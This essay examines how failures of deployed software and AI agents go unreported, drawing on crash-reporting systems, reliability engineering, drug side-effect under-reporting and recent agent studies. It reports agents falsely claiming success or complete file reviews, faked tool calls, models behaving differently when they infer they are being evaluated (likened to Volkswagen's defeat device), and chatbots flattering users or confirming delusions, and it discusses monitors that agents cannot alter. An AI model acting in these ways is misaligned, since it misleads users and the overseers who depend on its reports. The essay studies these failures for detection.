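Adams could estimate such long times because many installations ran the same code, so a few calendar years added up to a great many years of use. The share of 5,000-year faults was surprisingly similar across all nine products, between 31% and 35%.

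The two groups of faults that caused failures most often contained only 1.4% of the faults but caused 53.7% of the failures. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that about 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, a study of two releases of a commercial system, similarly found that a very small number of modules contained most of the faults discovered in operation.

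A company that fixes what its users report tends to start with the few faults that cause most of the trouble, because users meet faults in proportion to their frequency. Cobb and Mills calculated that fixing a fault found by testing realistic use would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as much as fixing one found by coverage testing. If a company gave every fault equal attention, about 62% of its repairs would go to the two rarest groups of faults and would prevent 3% of the failures.

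Repairs can introduce new faults. Hatton cites Adams for the finding that about one correction in seven is itself faulty. Cobb and Mills say that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the faults introduced by repairs caused failures unusually often. Adams concluded that once a product had been in use for some hundreds of months, the typical user would do better to install most fixes only after the problem occurred than to install every fix in advance.

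These results need to be applied to agents with care. The 5,000-year figure is for one user. If 10,000 customers run the software continuously, one of them will encounter that fault about every six months. According to *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, errors that are individually unlikely often produce a significant failure rate together. The rarest groups in Adams's data had a small combined failure rate, but the table counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. A fault that deletes a customer's records can be in the same row as an equally rare fault that misprints a page number. Because Adams worked from failure reports, the table also omits faults whose effects nobody noticed.

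### Windows Error Reporting

On a billion computers running all the time, one of Adams's 5,000-year faults would cause about 200,000 failures a year. Windows Error Reporting, the crash-collection system described in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, covered roughly that many computers. Microsoft started it in 1999, and it collected its first million reports within eight months. No team could read them one at a time, so most of the design dealt with sorting the reports.

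When a program crashes or hangs, the computer makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that was running and the position in the code where it stopped. Reports with the same label go into the same "bucket". Ideally, bugs and buckets would match one to one. If the user has agreed to report, the computer sends this label first. In over 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough data on the bucket and just adds one to its count.

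For the rest, Microsoft asks for more data, usually a small extract of the computer's memory. This includes a stack trace, the list of functions that were in progress when the program stopped, each called by the one before. A program on Microsoft's servers works back through the trace to find the function most likely to be at fault, then sorts the report again. It ignores functions that engineers know are never the root cause, such as the one that copies blocks of memory. In 2009 it used about 500 rules like this, and engineers were adding about one a week.

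Programmers then rank the buckets by size and start with the largest. Like Adams's failures, the reports are very unevenly spread. For the programs in a test version of Office 2010, a quarter of the reports fell into far fewer than 1% of the buckets, while around 90% of the buckets accounted for the last quarter of the reports.

If the programmer can't find the cause from the data in a bucket, the system can collect more from the next computers that report a failure in that bucket, such as their full memory, log files or settings. It normally collects three memory extracts per bucket every 30 days, but one team gathered 100,000 to work out why its program kept hanging. Sometimes the cause appears in none of the stack traces but can be found by comparing reports. In one set of crashes, the traces pointed to Windows' own event-tracing code, but 96% of the affected computers were running a particular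 driver from another company, far more than its market share would explain. The company eventually found the bug in its driver.

Once there is a fix, the system directs users whose crashes fall in that bucket to it, and programmers watch whether the count falls. In 2007 Microsoft noticed a rise in crashes on computers with one type of processor. The manufacturer had already found and documented the fault internally, but had not realized how common it was until Microsoft showed it the reports. It issued a patch on the tenth day, and within two days the reports had dropped to a fifth of their peak.

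Automated code analysis found more than 100,000 bugs in Windows Vista. Programmers then fixed 5,000 more that the analysis had missed and that the crash-reporting system had isolated in test releases. Microsoft also found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported by the system than one reported directly by a person, partly because a bug is easier to fix when its report records the program's internal state. The difference doesn't show that people's reports were less important, since people can also report errors that don't cause a crash, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

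The sorting goes wrong in two ways. A single bug can be spread over several buckets, which makes it look less common and lowers its ranking. In the test version of Office 2010, programmers often looked into a new bucket and found a bug they already knew. Microsoft also assumed that a report alone in its bucket was misfiled, because in its experience real bugs always recur. By that measure, up to 18% of Outlook's reports and 37% of PowerPoint's were in the wrong bucket. Different bugs can also share a bucket, but this is less common. As the rules improved, Microsoft moved under 4% of any month's crashes in the core of Windows to a different bucket. Programmers also tend to discover these mistakes, because after they fix the more common bug in a bucket, reports of the other keep arriving.

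Even if a bucket contains every crash report caused by one bug and no others, its size doesn't show how many people the bug affected, because one computer can send many reports. During a malware outbreak in 2007, infected computers crashed and restarted in a loop, and one of them sent 27,000 reports.

### Reliability growth and FRACAS

When engineers find and fix the fault behind each failure, failures should become less frequent. This is called reliability growth, and since the early 1970s engineers have fitted models to the times between past failures to predict future ones. Butler and Finelli quote figures for one experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs in its first version, 11% in its second and 0.26% in its third. Progress then slowed, and the sixth version still failed on 0.08%.

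Most programs become reliable more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th failure and its 130th, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. *Software reliability*, which reports an experiment that ran programs repeatedly with fresh random inputs, also found that failure rates varied widely between individual faults, which contradicted many of the models then in use.

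Reliability growth can only be measured if somebody records how much the system was used. Complaints about the shop's agent may halve because the shop fixed it or because half the customers left. Tandem Computers (1996), which tried the models on its own software during testing, found that the processor time spent running the software was the best measure of use, and that calendar time and the number of test cases did not give credible results. To count failures, its engineers could use raw problem reports without first sorting out duplicates, which saved time. However, those reports came from a test phase, and customers are likely to produce duplicates less evenly than a test team.

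Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example with self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues studied 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, dividing each month's count by the miles driven and looking for a trend. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But its disengagements were more bunched than a simple random process would produce, and after adjusting for that, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI had improved and Zoox had not. Ranking the companies by their raw totals would have given a different order.

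Engineers turn failures into reliability growth through a routine called the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff record each failure in a standard form, with the conditions under which it happened. They then find the cause, change the design or the procedure, and check later reports to see whether the failure has stopped. That last check is as important as the other steps, because many of the corrections Adams studied were faulty. Windows Error Reporting is in effect a FRACAS for crashes, with computers doing most of the clerical work.

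### What breaks for agents

The first step would miss the shop's false refunds, because they were silent failures and produced no crash report. Windows Error Reporting can catch silent failures that somebody has foreseen, because a program can send a report without crashing when a condition that its programmers expected always to hold turns out to be false. The shop could require that the agent never tell a customer a refund has gone through unless the payment system has confirmed it, and have separate software check every message against the payment records. Each breach would then produce an automatic report, much as a crash does. Pan and colleagues propose a similar but stricter system, in which every tool call, request for a password and outgoing message would pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot alter and that could block an action as well as record it. Both approaches depend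 on somebody thinking of the rule, so they would miss an agent that talks customers out of refunds they are owed unless somebody had written a rule against it.

Complaints are even harder to group than crash reports, because a crash report records where in the code the program failed and a complaint has only a description. "Where is my money" could come from the timeout fault, a slow bank or a mistyped card number. Customers with the same problem will also describe it differently. An operator who sorts complaints by their wording will therefore split one fault into several groups, or put different faults in the same group, more often than Microsoft did with crash reports.

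Hatton uses the term "diagnostic distance" for the number of changes in a system's state between the moment a fault takes effect and the moment somebody sees a failure. A C program that tries to read memory address zero stops at once, and the stack trace leads to the line at fault. Hatton contrasts this with a faulty comparison of two numbers in a Fortran package of more than 70,000 lines. The only visible effect was that results from two computers agreed to two decimal places instead of four in some parts of the data. Hatton and a colleague spent three months, on and off, tracing the fault.

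Agents are usually more like the Fortran package. Huo and colleagues report that the record of a long task can run to more than 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, most of them irrelevant to the failure. They describe a tool, Graphectory, that converts such a record into a graph of the agent's actions and their order. This graph might serve some of the purposes of a stack trace. The record of every false refund at the shop contains a payment request, a timeout and a reassuring message in that order, so an operator could put all the tasks with that pattern in one bucket, however the customers worded their complaints. The graph would not help with a failure of judgement, where the agent takes its usual actions but writes the wrong thing.

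Because an agent's output varies, an engineer may also be unable to reproduce a failure that a customer reported accurately. Suppose the agent mishandles a certain request 5% of the time. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing ten correct answers, and could conclude that the customer was mistaken. By the 3/n rule, the engineer needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. After the repair, the engineer needs about 60 more attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and many more to show that it is close to zero. Huo and colleagues add that a failure the engineer does see may come from chance, the agent's environment or a real defect, and that current testing tools give little help in replaying a run exactly.

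The agent may also have changed since the customer complained. Operators edit prompts and swap models far more often than IBM released operating systems, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid for the next. If an agent handles 200 tasks a day, its operator edits the prompt every week, and each edit invalidates the earlier evidence, the operator never has more than 1,400 tasks of usable evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate then stays above 0.2%, even after years without a failure. With 100,000 tasks a day, the same weekly edits would matter much less.

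Pan and colleagues suggest that the operator treat every change of model, prompt or tool as a repair, retest whatever it might affect, and keep the version as a variable in the statistics so that failure rates before and after can be compared. Discarding all the old evidence after a change would be too strict, since a new sentence in the prompt about delivery times probably has no effect on refunds. But the operator can't be sure of that, because a prompt has no separate modules to contain a change. The operator also needs logs that link each task to the exact configuration that handled it, the tools used, any human intervention, and the outcome and its severity. Pan and colleagues also want public incident registries to publish how much each system was used. Without those figures, they treat incident reports as evidence about causes and don't calculate rates from them.

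The ranking would also have to account for severity. Sorting by count works fairly well for crashes because most of them do the user about the same amount of harm. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 500 late refunds cost the shop £5 each to sort out and one deleted customer database costs £200,000, the deleted database should rank first, even with only one report. Copying Microsoft's rule of treating lone reports as misfiled would therefore be dangerous.

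Most of this is still a plan. Pan and colleagues work through the self-driving cars, a laboratory test of an image classifier and a simulation of perception errors, but none of these cases uses records from a working agent. The methods should carry over best to failures that leave a trace in a system the agent does not control, such as the shop's payment records. For other failures, the first entry in the FRACAS has to come from a person who notices something wrong.

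## Which failures an outsider can notice

People outside the organisation can report an agent's failure only if they can see it. Who can see it depends on where its effects appear and how much the observer understands.

| Who can notice | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | A coding agent says a plugin should now start normally, and it hangs | The user starts the plugin |
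| The user, later | An airline's agent confirms a $686 refund that the airline's database does not contain | The user's card statement |
| Only a specialist | A coding agent's database update can leave some tables without indexes, which make searches fast | Somebody who knows databases reads the code |
| Only an affected third party | A recruiter's agent discards every CV that arrives as a scanned image | A well-qualified applicant hears nothing |
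| Nobody without the logs | An agent says it has read every file in a security audit, and it never opened some of them | The record of which files it opened |

The plugin and database examples come from real programming sessions in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The refund example comes from a simulated conversation in Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), and the audit example from a test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The recruiter example is hypothetical.

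The same failure can belong in different rows for different users. A database engineer might spot the missing indexes in the first week, while a shop owner who had an agent write the whole system may never learn what an index is. Failures also move between rows over time. A security hole in one of the unopened files becomes noticeable once an attacker uses it to get in. People can also see an effect without recognising it as a failure. The rejected applicant knows that no reply came, but may not suspect a fault because applicants often get no reply.

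The best evidence on failures that users notice at once comes from programmers. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 failures, counting only those the developer objected to in the conversation. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of them and misreported its own work in 23%. About 90% did no harm beyond extra work and lost trust, and only eleven did damage that was hard to reverse. Of the fixes visible in the logs, the agent made only 3% without prompting.

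These are only the failures that somebody caught while the agent was still at work, so they offer limited reassurance about damage. Tang and colleagues point out that their method misses errors that developers quietly work around, and misses some kinds more than others. Developers tend to say so when the agent ignores an instruction, but they may just fix a small coding error in the editor.

### Gray failure

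Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" when a system's monitoring results differ from what its users experience. Peng Huang and colleagues described the problem in a 2017 paper. According to *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019), their examples include random packet loss, memory leaks and slow performance. These partial faults can escape detection because the component keeps running. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of users who have spent an hour trying to get requests through a datacentre's overloaded firewall. Probes inside the datacentre correctly report that the service is healthy, but they miss the problem because their requests don't pass through the firewall.

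Agents fit into all four combinations of what the monitor shows and what users see:

| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor shows no problem | The agent works, or it fails where neither can see, as in the half-read audit | Gray failure: the dashboard shows a refund as resolved and the money has not arrived |
| Monitor shows a problem | A payment request fails and sets off an alarm, but a retry succeeds before the customer notices | The agent stops answering |

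Complaints are most useful in the top right cell. The top left cell is ambiguous because a working agent and an undetected failure look the same there. This matters less for a cloud service, whose users find out whether it works by sending a request and waiting for the answer. An agent's user often learns the outcome from the agent itself, so if the agent falsely reports success and the user believes it, the failure moves from the right column to the left.

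In a later talk at NC State University, Huang called "differential observability" the key feature of gray failure and presented Panorama, a tool that can turn any component of a large system into an observer. Software that checks the shop agent's messages against the payment records would be such an observer, and the shop could learn of an error without waiting for a customer to spot it on a bank statement.

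### Agents that report success falsely

Yang and colleagues measured how often coding agents make false claims about their work. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They took one work report from each session that had one, and kept 435 after removing those that were out of scope or that they could not settle. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's tool records up to that point, and another checked the result. In 162 reports, or 37%, the records contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. Of these, 57 reports had three or more such claims.

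An unsupported claim may turn out to be true, and a false one may be trivial, so the 37% figure is not the share of work that failed. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added 4 and the total was 10. In a more serious case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unfinished. The agent really had run the tests and uploaded the result, which made its report more convincing.

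Users seem to object to only some of the false or unsupported claims that agents make. About 3,640 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found involved misreporting, so developers visibly objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues looked at no more than one report per session and still found a false or unsupported claim in 32% of the 500 they sampled. The comparison is rough, because Yang and colleagues used only one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and a researcher checking the records will flag overstatements that a developer would let pass. But these users were programmers who could run the code, and most other users have fewer ways to check a report.

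Advani studied 9,876 customer service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and a program then checks the final state of the database. Agents failed in 22% of the airline and retail conversations. In nearly half of those failures, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, the agent reported success in its closing message. The same happened in 15 of the 4,050 telecom conversations, or about one in 270.

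The simulated telecom customer could check independently whether the repair had worked. This may have led agents to make fewer false claims, or let the customer catch them before the conversation ended. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed such a check, and it also differed from the others in other ways. If it holds, failures that customers can easily check are the least likely to remain after the conversation, and complaints would be scarcest where false claims are most common.

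An automated monitor may be no better placed than the customer to notice a false success. Advani asked five AI models to read the conversations and pick out the false successes. The best result was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving models the full task specification did not help. The models tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. The customer reads the same closing message, so it can mislead both of them, a common-cause failure.

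File reviews are harder still for a user to judge, because a review that skipped a file can look the same as a complete one. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects in the files. They ran the models 1,140 times and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% it did not mention the unopened files.

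Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to look further. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. Even if the rates were much lower, complaints would be a poor way to detect this failure, because the user receives a tidy document with nothing obviously wrong in it. If a missed security hole causes trouble two years later, the victim is unlikely to trace it to a file that an agent didn't open.

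### Failures that users like

Some failures are visible to users but draw no complaint because users like them, as many did at first with the flattering GPT-4o update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious form of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against them. An agent that sends messages on someone's behalf could fail in the same ways.

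AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its grades with people's, over 95% were within one level. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

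Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when the text showed signs that the user had actually adopted a value judgement or acted on the advice, often with regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it.

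Users may eventually complain about a message they regret, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy may not complain, because they see nothing to regret. Friends and relatives are probably best placed to notice the problem. However, they may see the user's behaviour change without knowing that a chatbot was involved, and the user may already suspect them of being part of the plot.

The ratings are limited because the people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Some of these cases also may not be failures. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. A person who asks for help with a difficult message, sends it and is pleased with the result may have had good help. A complaints desk can't decide which cases are failures because it has no standard besides the user's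 satisfaction.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The fault in Volkswagen's diesel cars was hard to catch through complaints because the cars passed their official tests and their owners saw nothing wrong. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

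An owner cannot judge how much nitrogen oxide is in the exhaust. The owner may even have benefited, since such software could allow better performance or fuel economy (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The EPA, the American environmental regulator, told owners that the cars were no safety hazard and were still legal to drive, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. The harm fell on people who breathed the air, and they could not trace an asthma attack to a particular make of car.

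The regulator chose some of the used cars for its laboratory checks based on consumer complaints. But it tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither those checks nor the manufacturers' own tests of cars in use revealed a problem.

A team from West Virginia University raised the alarm. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes that covered motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Their report does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies two as Volkswagens, and Yacobucci says that a BMW was able to meet the targets.

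| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory cycle | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | 0.022 g/km, below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen B | 0.016 g/km, below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly rural route |

The cars' own diagnostic systems showed no fault codes. Cold starts could not explain the difference either, because the engines were already warm on the road, and a warm engine normally emits less than one started cold, as in the laboratory cycle.

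The road test worked because only the university team measured the gas in driving that the software did not recognise as a test. One instrumented car was enough to show that something was wrong. The regulator's laboratory could measure the gas, but only in a cycle the software recognised. The owners drove in ordinary conditions every day, but they had no instruments, so another million of them would not have helped.

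The group that commissioned the study wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, according to slides from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. The team was not looking for fraud. The project award was about $69,387, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

The measurements did not show why the two cars emitted so much. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. Its engineers admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, nearly sixteen months after the university finished its report. Other diesel cars also did worse on the road than in the laboratory. The UK government's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* found a large gap too, but when Yacobucci wrote, regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using defeat devices in the affair. A gap between test and field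 results therefore shows that a metric is misleading, but further investigation has to establish whether the metric is blind or gamed.

An agent could behave like these cars without anyone having programmed it to. Smyth and colleagues say a major threat to safety benchmarks is that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being evaluated. They tried to reduce the risk by making their tasks look like ordinary work. The refund shop could go further and test its agent in live use. Staff could buy and return real goods through the public website, using ordinary customer accounts, and check whether the refunds arrived.

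### Checks for failures that draw no complaints

Complaints cannot reveal a failure whose effects no outsider can perceive, such as a defect in a file nobody has opened yet. They also cannot reveal a failure that continues to please the only person who sees it, or harm that looks to each victim like ordinary bad luck. Adding users would not help in these cases, because the new users would be no better able to notice the failure. Complaints can, however, reveal failures that only specialists would notice, if at least a few users are specialists.

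The alternative is to choose cases at random and examine what happened. The table shows how many random cases are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. These numbers come from the arithmetic behind the 3/n rule, assuming that the checker recognises the failure on sight.

| Failure | Rate found | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claim in a coding agent's report | 37% | 7 |
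| False claim of success in simulated airline and retail service | About 10% | 28 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs in a chat | 1 in 1,300 | About 3,900 |
| Severe potential for distorted actions in a chat | 1 in 6,000 | About 18,000 |

The number of cases an outsider has to check depends on how common the failure is, not on how many users the agent has. Three cars were enough in West Virginia's study because every car of the affected models had the defeat device. One employee could compare 28 refund conversations with the bank's records in a morning. Finding failures that affect one conversation in thousands requires an automated reader, and automated readers make mistakes.

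AI judges make fewer mistakes when they have good instructions and the right records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks an agent's report into claims and compares each one with the tool records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers gave it the records and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. For customer service, Advani trained a much simpler program on the wording of conversations. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of its flags were false alarms.

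A check against records can miss a failure if the records are wrong. The shop's own entry, for example, contains the same false "refunded" as the agent's message. An agent may also falsify a record that it can write to. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 incident that found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The bank's statement is better evidence because neither the agent nor the shop's software can change it.

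For other failures, a person needs to audit the outcomes. The recruiter could reread fifty applications that the agent discarded, which would reveal the problem with scanned CVs even if no applicant complained. A company that uses agents for security audits could pay an expert to repeat a few of the audits from scratch. Both cost more than reading complaints, and the expert may miss the same defects as the agent.

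Failures that users like are the hardest to audit, because there is often no independent record, such as a bank statement, to check them against. Anthropic suggests user interviews and studies that follow people across several conversations. Interviewing people a month later might well reveal messages they regret sending. It would be less likely to reveal false beliefs that users still hold, since those users would presumably say the conversation had helped. An auditor would have to check the belief itself, which may mean asking the relatives the user accuses, and few users would agree to that.

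## How many failures are reported, and by whom

A company that audits random cases can count its agent's failures directly. A company that relies on complaints has to work backwards, and for that it needs to know how many failures go unreported. The expected number of reports is a product of four quantities:

reports = tasks × failure share × noticed share × reporting rate

The failure share is the proportion of tasks that the agent spoils. The noticed share is the proportion of those failures that somebody recognises, and the reporting rate is the proportion of noticed failures that somebody reports. With illustrative values for a large agent, the chain looks like this:

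| Step | Share that passes | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | | 100,000 |
| Failures | 0.2% | 200 |
| Noticed failures | 25% | 50 |
| Reports | 4% | 2 |

One failure in a hundred leads to a report. If each of the 50 people who notice a failure on a given day has a 4% chance of reporting it, the company can expect two reports that day, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%. Whether two reports a day would stand out depends on how many other complaints the company gets. A small operator with 1,000 tasks a day and the same rates would get one report every 50 days on average. The third premise is therefore much more likely to hold for a large operator than for a small one, even if their agents and customers are identical.

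Estimating failures from reports is harder because the errors multiply. If the true share of failures noticed and the true reporting rate could each be half or double the values in the table, two reports a day could mean anywhere from 50 to 800 failures a day.

### Side effects of medicines

Researchers have measured under-reporting most thoroughly for the side effects of medicines, which doctors can report voluntarily to national schemes. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to such a scheme. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

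Researchers identified the reactions in these studies, including some that the patient's own doctor may have missed or blamed on the illness. The median of 6% therefore covers both noticing and reporting, so it is comparable to the 1% of all failures that produce a report in the example, not to the 4%. If the agent's users noticed and reported failures as often as the doctors noticed and reported reactions, 200 failures a day would produce between 4 and 36 reports.

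Serious harm is not reliably reported more often than minor harm. In five general-practice studies, Hazell and Shakir found median under-reporting of 95% for all adverse drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin, in which the national scheme had received reports of 4% of the cases. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, staff had submitted reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. These rates vary too much for any one of them to be applied to AI agents.

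The reasons for not reporting probably carry over to AI agents better than the rates do. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies and sorted the reasons using an expanded version of Inman's "seven deadly sins", a list from 1976. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical equivalent for someone using an agent.

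| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it | Equivalent for an agent's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 86% | 38% | Does not know where to report, or that a wrong answer is worth reporting |
| Lethargy | 85% | 33% | Fixes the mistake and gets on with the day |
| Complacency | 46% | 29% | Assumes the company tested the agent and knows its faults |
| Diffidence | 45% | 27% | Suspects that the instructions were at fault and fears looking foolish |
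| Insecurity about the cause | 34% | 34% | Cannot tell whether the agent or the bank lost the refund |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% | Finds only the agent's own chat window |
| Indifference | 28% | 24% | Thinks one report will change nothing |

Age, sex and profession made little difference. Training sessions raised the number of reports, but the effect faded. Response rates to the surveys went as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer. Health professionals too busy to report side effects may also be too busy to fill in a questionnaire about reporting, in which case lethargy is more common than the table suggests.

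There is some direct evidence of the same obstacles with AI. Many of the AI flaw researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (2026) were unaware of the existing reporting options, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or did not know which applied to a given flaw. If specialists don't know where to report a flaw, ordinary users are unlikely to know either. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that some rating buttons gave no lasting sign that a rating had gone through. The idea that a second click might empty the thumb icon again confused participants, and some would have worried that the company had not recorded their feedback.

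But a doctor gains nothing by reporting a side effect, while a customer who complains about a missing £40 may get it back. The reporting rate is probably well above 4% for missing refunds and probably below 4% for slightly wrong summaries, which users can correct faster than they can find the form.

### What AI users notice and report

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough guide to the share of failures that users notice. Potts and Sudhof used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to classify 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 62,557 as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed, so the user gave at least some sign in 21%, which is close to the 25% in the example.

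But 63% of the conversations had only one message from the user, so those users had no chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that drew no objection dropped to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models, which failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, as expected in a test with no second message. A user who said nothing may also have noticed the failure. The most common pattern among the failures was "the walkaway", where the user leaves abruptly without explanation, and some of those users presumably left because they had seen the mistake.

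Users rarely press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to around 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Automated analysis classed about 7% of their messages as negative, which is roughly twelve negative messages for every rating of either kind.

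*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) found even fewer ratings in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, complained in the conversation 199 times and repeated a question 10,337 times. All had volunteered to share their logs, so they may have been more willing than average to give feedback. Neither set of figures gives a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many failures the users noticed, and people may repeat a question for reasons other than a failure.

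Programmers often complain about an agent's work, but they complain to the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions and found that users of Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back after about half of their prompts. Objecting in the conversation is part of getting the work done, while telling Anthropic is an extra task. Programmers can also reject work without saying anything. Before saving the result to the project, users deleted about 30% of the code written by all the agents in the study. Some of that code was probably fine and no longer needed, but any failures in it would not appear in a count of complaints.

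### Who reports and who does not

City governments face the same problem with fallen trees and leaking pipes. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports in New York and Chicago and found that some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents had degrees, incomes were higher, more of the population was white and people lived closer together. Residents also reported problems faster when they were more hazardous. A city that repairs problems in the order residents report them will give quicker service to the neighbourhoods that report fastest.

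Complaints about an agent are probably skewed in a similar way. Experts notice more errors, can describe them precisely, and know where to report them. Business customers often have a contract and a named person to contact, while users of a free product have a form. A company that reads only its support tickets may therefore think its agent fails mostly at the tasks large customers use it for.

People who post in public tend to report different failures. Dai and colleagues note that the flattering GPT-4o update was well suited to going viral because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI took no comparable public action in response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that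 the delusions were a more complex problem, which OpenAI could not fix by restoring an earlier version. They speculate that the format also mattered, since likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same problem, while each Reddit thread was about one person's case.

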